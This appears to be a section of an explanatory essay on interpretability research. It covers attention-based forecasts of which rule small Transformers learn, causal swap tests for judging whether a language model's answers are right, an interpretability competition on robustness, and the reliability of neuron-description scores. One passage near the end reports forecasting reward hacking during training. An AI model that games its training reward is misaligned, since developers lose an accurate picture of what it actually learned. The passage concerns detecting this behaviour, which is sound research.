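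A second experiment used 79 larger Transformers that turned statements into questions. Given "My dog who doesn't sing does dance", a network that had learned the grammatical rule would begin with "Does", while one that had learned to move the first auxiliary verb would begin with "Doesn't". The presence of a head that focused on the main verb's auxiliary in familiar sentences again predicted that a network would follow the grammatical rule. Of the networks with this head, 76% did so, only about nine percentage points more than the roughly 67% that the published figures imply for all 79.

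### When removing the pattern strengthens the rule

Li and colleagues used a causal intervention to test whether the bracket-tracking heads caused the networks to follow the nesting rule. They forced every head to spread its attention evenly, which erased the bracket-tracking pattern, and left the rest of the computation unchanged. If the pattern implemented the rule, the networks should then have followed the rule less.

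This happened in networks with heads that consistently favoured the offending brackets. But a more common type of head switched between favouring offending and other brackets, depending on how the string ended. Networks with these switching heads followed the nesting rule *more* closely once the pattern was gone, so the heads had been suppressing the rule. People could still use the heads to predict that a network would follow the rule, just as they can use a barometer to predict a storm it doesn't cause.

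Li and colleagues report in an appendix that the reversal depends on how they classify the heads. It appears when they classify heads by what they do on the *new* strings. When they classify heads by what they do on familiar strings, as in the forecast, removing either type tends to weaken the nesting rule. A quarter of the switching heads behaved like the other type on the new strings, which may account for some of the difference. In the question experiment, removing the head had almost no effect either way. The researchers call the reversal "a proof of existence" rather than a general result.

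Erasing the attention patterns lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6 percentage points on average, but it often had large effects on new ones. Researchers who had tested only familiar strings might have concluded that attention hardly mattered.

### Checking whether a language model's answer is right

In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) predicted whether a language model's answer to a given question was correct. They mainly used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on five tasks whose internal mechanisms earlier research had at least partly identified.

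In one task, the model has to say whether an item's price lies between two limits. A sensible algorithm would compare the price with each limit and answer "yes" if it passes both comparisons. To find where the model stores the result of a comparison, the researchers swap internal values between two runs. Suppose the limits are $5 and $10, and the item costs $7 in run A and $12 in run B. The model answers "yes" in A and "no" in B. The researchers then rerun A with these internal values:

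$$r_{\text{new}} = (I - Q^{\top}Q)\,r_A + Q^{\top}Q\,r_B$$

Here $r_A$ and $r_B$ are lists of the model's internal values at the same place in runs A and B, and $Q^{\top}Q$ picks out the part that supposedly stores the comparison with the upper limit. The new list takes that part from B and everything else from A. If that part does store the comparison, the model will now answer "no", even though the price in the question is still $7.

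Huang and colleagues use the same kind of swap to judge whether a model's answer to a new question is correct. They copy the stored comparison from the new question into several runs on familiar questions that the model answered correctly, and check whether the answers change as the algorithm implies. If they do, the model has probably made the comparison properly, so its answer to the new question is probably correct. They call this "counterfactual simulation", but "swap test" is clearer here because the prediction test of that name is different.

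They compared it with two common methods. One uses the model's confidence, the probability it assigns to its own answer. The other trains a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell right answers from wrong ones using the model's internal values at the end of the prompt. The table shows the probability that each method ranks a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, first for familiar questions and then for changed ones.

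| Task and change | Confidence | Probe | Swap test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price between two limits; new currency format | 0.80 → 0.63 | 0.96 → 0.63 | 0.91 → 0.86 |
| Completing a sentence with the right name; names in another language | 0.94 → 0.77 | 0.82 → 0.61 | 1.00 → 1.00 |
| Multiple-choice exam; distracting text added | 0.81 → 0.77 | 0.80 → 0.69 | 0.79 → 0.81 |
| Following an instruction; prompt reworded | 0.68 → 0.74 | 0.94 → 0.65 | 0.92 → 0.77 |

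The swap test was best on only two of the five tasks when the questions were familiar, but it was best in eight of ten tests when the questions were changed. The probe had apparently learned signs of a right answer that were no longer reliable after the change. Its score also depended on which part of the model it was trained on. In the task with names, a probe trained on the part that stores the key variable scored 0.81 on changed questions, compared with 0.54 for one trained on parts that play no causal role.

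Huang and colleagues conclude that only features the model uses can reliably signal its behaviour. The switching heads are a counterexample if "only" is taken strictly, but the studies make different comparisons. Li and colleagues compare many networks, where a by-product of learning a rule can reveal the rule, while Huang and colleagues compare many answers from one model. A causal role is also not enough to make a feature a reliable signal. Huang and colleagues found some early-layer values that strongly affected the answer but were poor predictors of whether it was correct, probably because the model computes them properly whether or not its final answer is right.

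In the swap test, researchers run the model on the new question first, so they are not predicting its answer. They use the test to judge whether to trust the answer the model has just given, and they need to know an algorithm that solves the task. The forecasts from attention did not require running the networks on the new strings, but researchers needed many similar networks to show that the attention pattern was a reliable sign. A bank with a single large loan model would have neither a known algorithm for the task nor many similar networks to compare.

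### The AIMO Interpretability Challenge

*AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (2026), by Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, presents a competition named after the AI Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for AI systems that solve olympiad problems. Entrants get a problem and a model that solves it, and must predict whether the model will still succeed when someone rewrites the problem. Some rewrites change only names or wording, or add typing errors or irrelevant facts. Others make the problem unsolvable, so the right response is to point this out. On one problem, GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from 100% to 60% after a rewording. On another, Qwen3.5's accuracy fell from 100% to 10% when the problem had no solution.

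Entrants may use the model's weights, its internal values and the probabilities it assigns to words. In the organizers' early trials, where guessing would score 50%, a probe scored 58% and a classifier based on the model's confidence scored 69%. The organizers planned to publish the final leaderboard on 1 December, but it doesn't seem to be public as of 5 December 2026. They also planned to hold a workshop on 11 or 12 December.

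*Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?* (Ishraq, Nahid and colleagues, 2026) describes one team's entry. The team trained probes to estimate, from a model's internal values, how long a reference model would reason about a problem, and used this as a measure of difficulty. They then predicted that models would be robust on easier problems. On the hidden validation cases, their predictions were right on 10 of 14 for small models and 14 of 21 in the main track, compared with 9 and 12 for giving the same answer every time for each model. On 34 further cases with known labels, the probes got 28 right, compared with 24 for a method that used only the length of the problem's text. However, the team had used these 34 cases to decide that models should be more robust on easier problems.

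The relation reversed on a different set of mathematics problems, where models were less robust on the easier ones. The probes also failed a causal test like those above. When the team pushed one model's internal values in the direction that the probes associated with harder problems, the probes' readings rose but the model did not reason for longer.

The Fields Model Initiative's *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* website advertises the contest as a way to tell "which AI truly understands the problem", but the labels may not be suited to this. In the organizers' published data, whenever two of the models had labels for the same problem, the labels agreed, so robustness there depended on the problem rather than the model. In a small sample, the unsolvable rewrites determined the label more often than any other kind. An entrant could do well by recognizing problems that most models get wrong,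 without learning much about how any one model reasons. Ishraq and colleagues also found that the organizers' probe averaged only 50% across the model's layers, so its 58% came partly from picking the best layer afterwards.

### Scoring descriptions of neurons

Other researchers predict the activity of a single neuron instead of the model's output. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) describes the method that OpenAI introduced in 2023. GPT-4 looked at text on which a neuron was active and wrote a description, such as "words about cooking". It then used the description alone to predict how active the neuron would be at each word of new text. The score is a correlation:

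$$\text{score} = \operatorname{corr}(\text{predicted activity}, \text{actual activity})$$

OpenAI did this for all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older language model. Only about 1,000 descriptions scored 0.8 or more. Many researchers now apply the same idea to "features", which are patterns of activity that a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, extracts from a model. They hope that features correspond to single concepts more often than neurons do.

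The scores depend heavily on how researchers run the test. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) varied the source of the text, the random choice of examples, the model that wrote the descriptions and their wording. Together, these choices affected scores more than the type of autoencoder did, though researchers often want to compare autoencoder types. With OpenAI's scoring method on one small model, the random choice of examples alone accounted for 59% of the variation. The ten best-described features in one random draw of examples did not reliably overlap with the ten best in another.

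A more basic objection is that a high score may not depend on the description at all. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, tested simple rules that use only the way researchers assembled the examples. In one popular test, a language model sees text with some words marked and judges whether they match the description. Decoys had an average of 3.6 marks, while the other examples had 1.9. A rule that counted marks, given the number used in decoys, scored 97%, while the language models that read the descriptions scored 84%. OpenAI's published data had a similar flaw. For each neuron, the files listed the texts with the strongest activity first. Across 400 neurons, a rule based on this order had a correlation of 0.23 with the actual activity, compared with 0.16 for GPT-4's predictions.

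These rules provide the baseline that the original scores lacked, but they do not show that the descriptions are worthless. When Chen removed the clues by cutting texts at random points, one scoring model reached a correlation of 0.33 using the real descriptions and 0.01 using descriptions shuffled between features. Chen did not find that published rankings of features were wrong.

Even a perfect description of a neuron would not be enough to predict the model's behaviour. Someone who knows that a neuron in the loan model responds to missed payments still has to find out what the rest of the network does with its output.

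### Forecasts that nobody has to understand

Some recent work predicts behaviour without using descriptions or explanations. *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task* (2026) trains a separate model to forecast what a reasoning model will do, using one example of its written reasoning. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that a statistical model forecast reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score in training without doing what its developers intended. The forecast used measurements taken during training, such as how varied the outputs were, and scored 0.82 on the same scale as the tables above.

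A developer could use such a forecast to stop a training run in time. The developer could then predict the system's behaviour with a tool, as an applicant could with a calculator that applies the bank's 500 weights. But a number between 0 and 1 does not show how the system's elements fit together, so it does not make the system more understandable.

Li and colleagues would object to drawing the line there. They hold that testable predictions about unseen conditions are one standard of understanding, and that an account of a network can be good science even if it does not match the mechanism. In their results, the 15 attention numbers predicted only slightly better than the bracket-tracking head, but the head alone gave the researchers a reason to expect one rule over the other, because they could see what it was tracking. They learned something about which rule a network had adopted, but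 the intervention then showed that they did not know how the network carried it out. This partial understanding is available only to people who can read attention weights.

For people outside the research team, what a forecast says matters more than how an algorithm produced it. A user who learns that a network follows the nesting rule can work out its answer to any string of brackets, while one who learns only that its latest answer is probably wrong needs another forecast for the next answer. None of these studies tested what users could predict after seeing the forecasts, so the benefit to people outside the research team is unmeasured.
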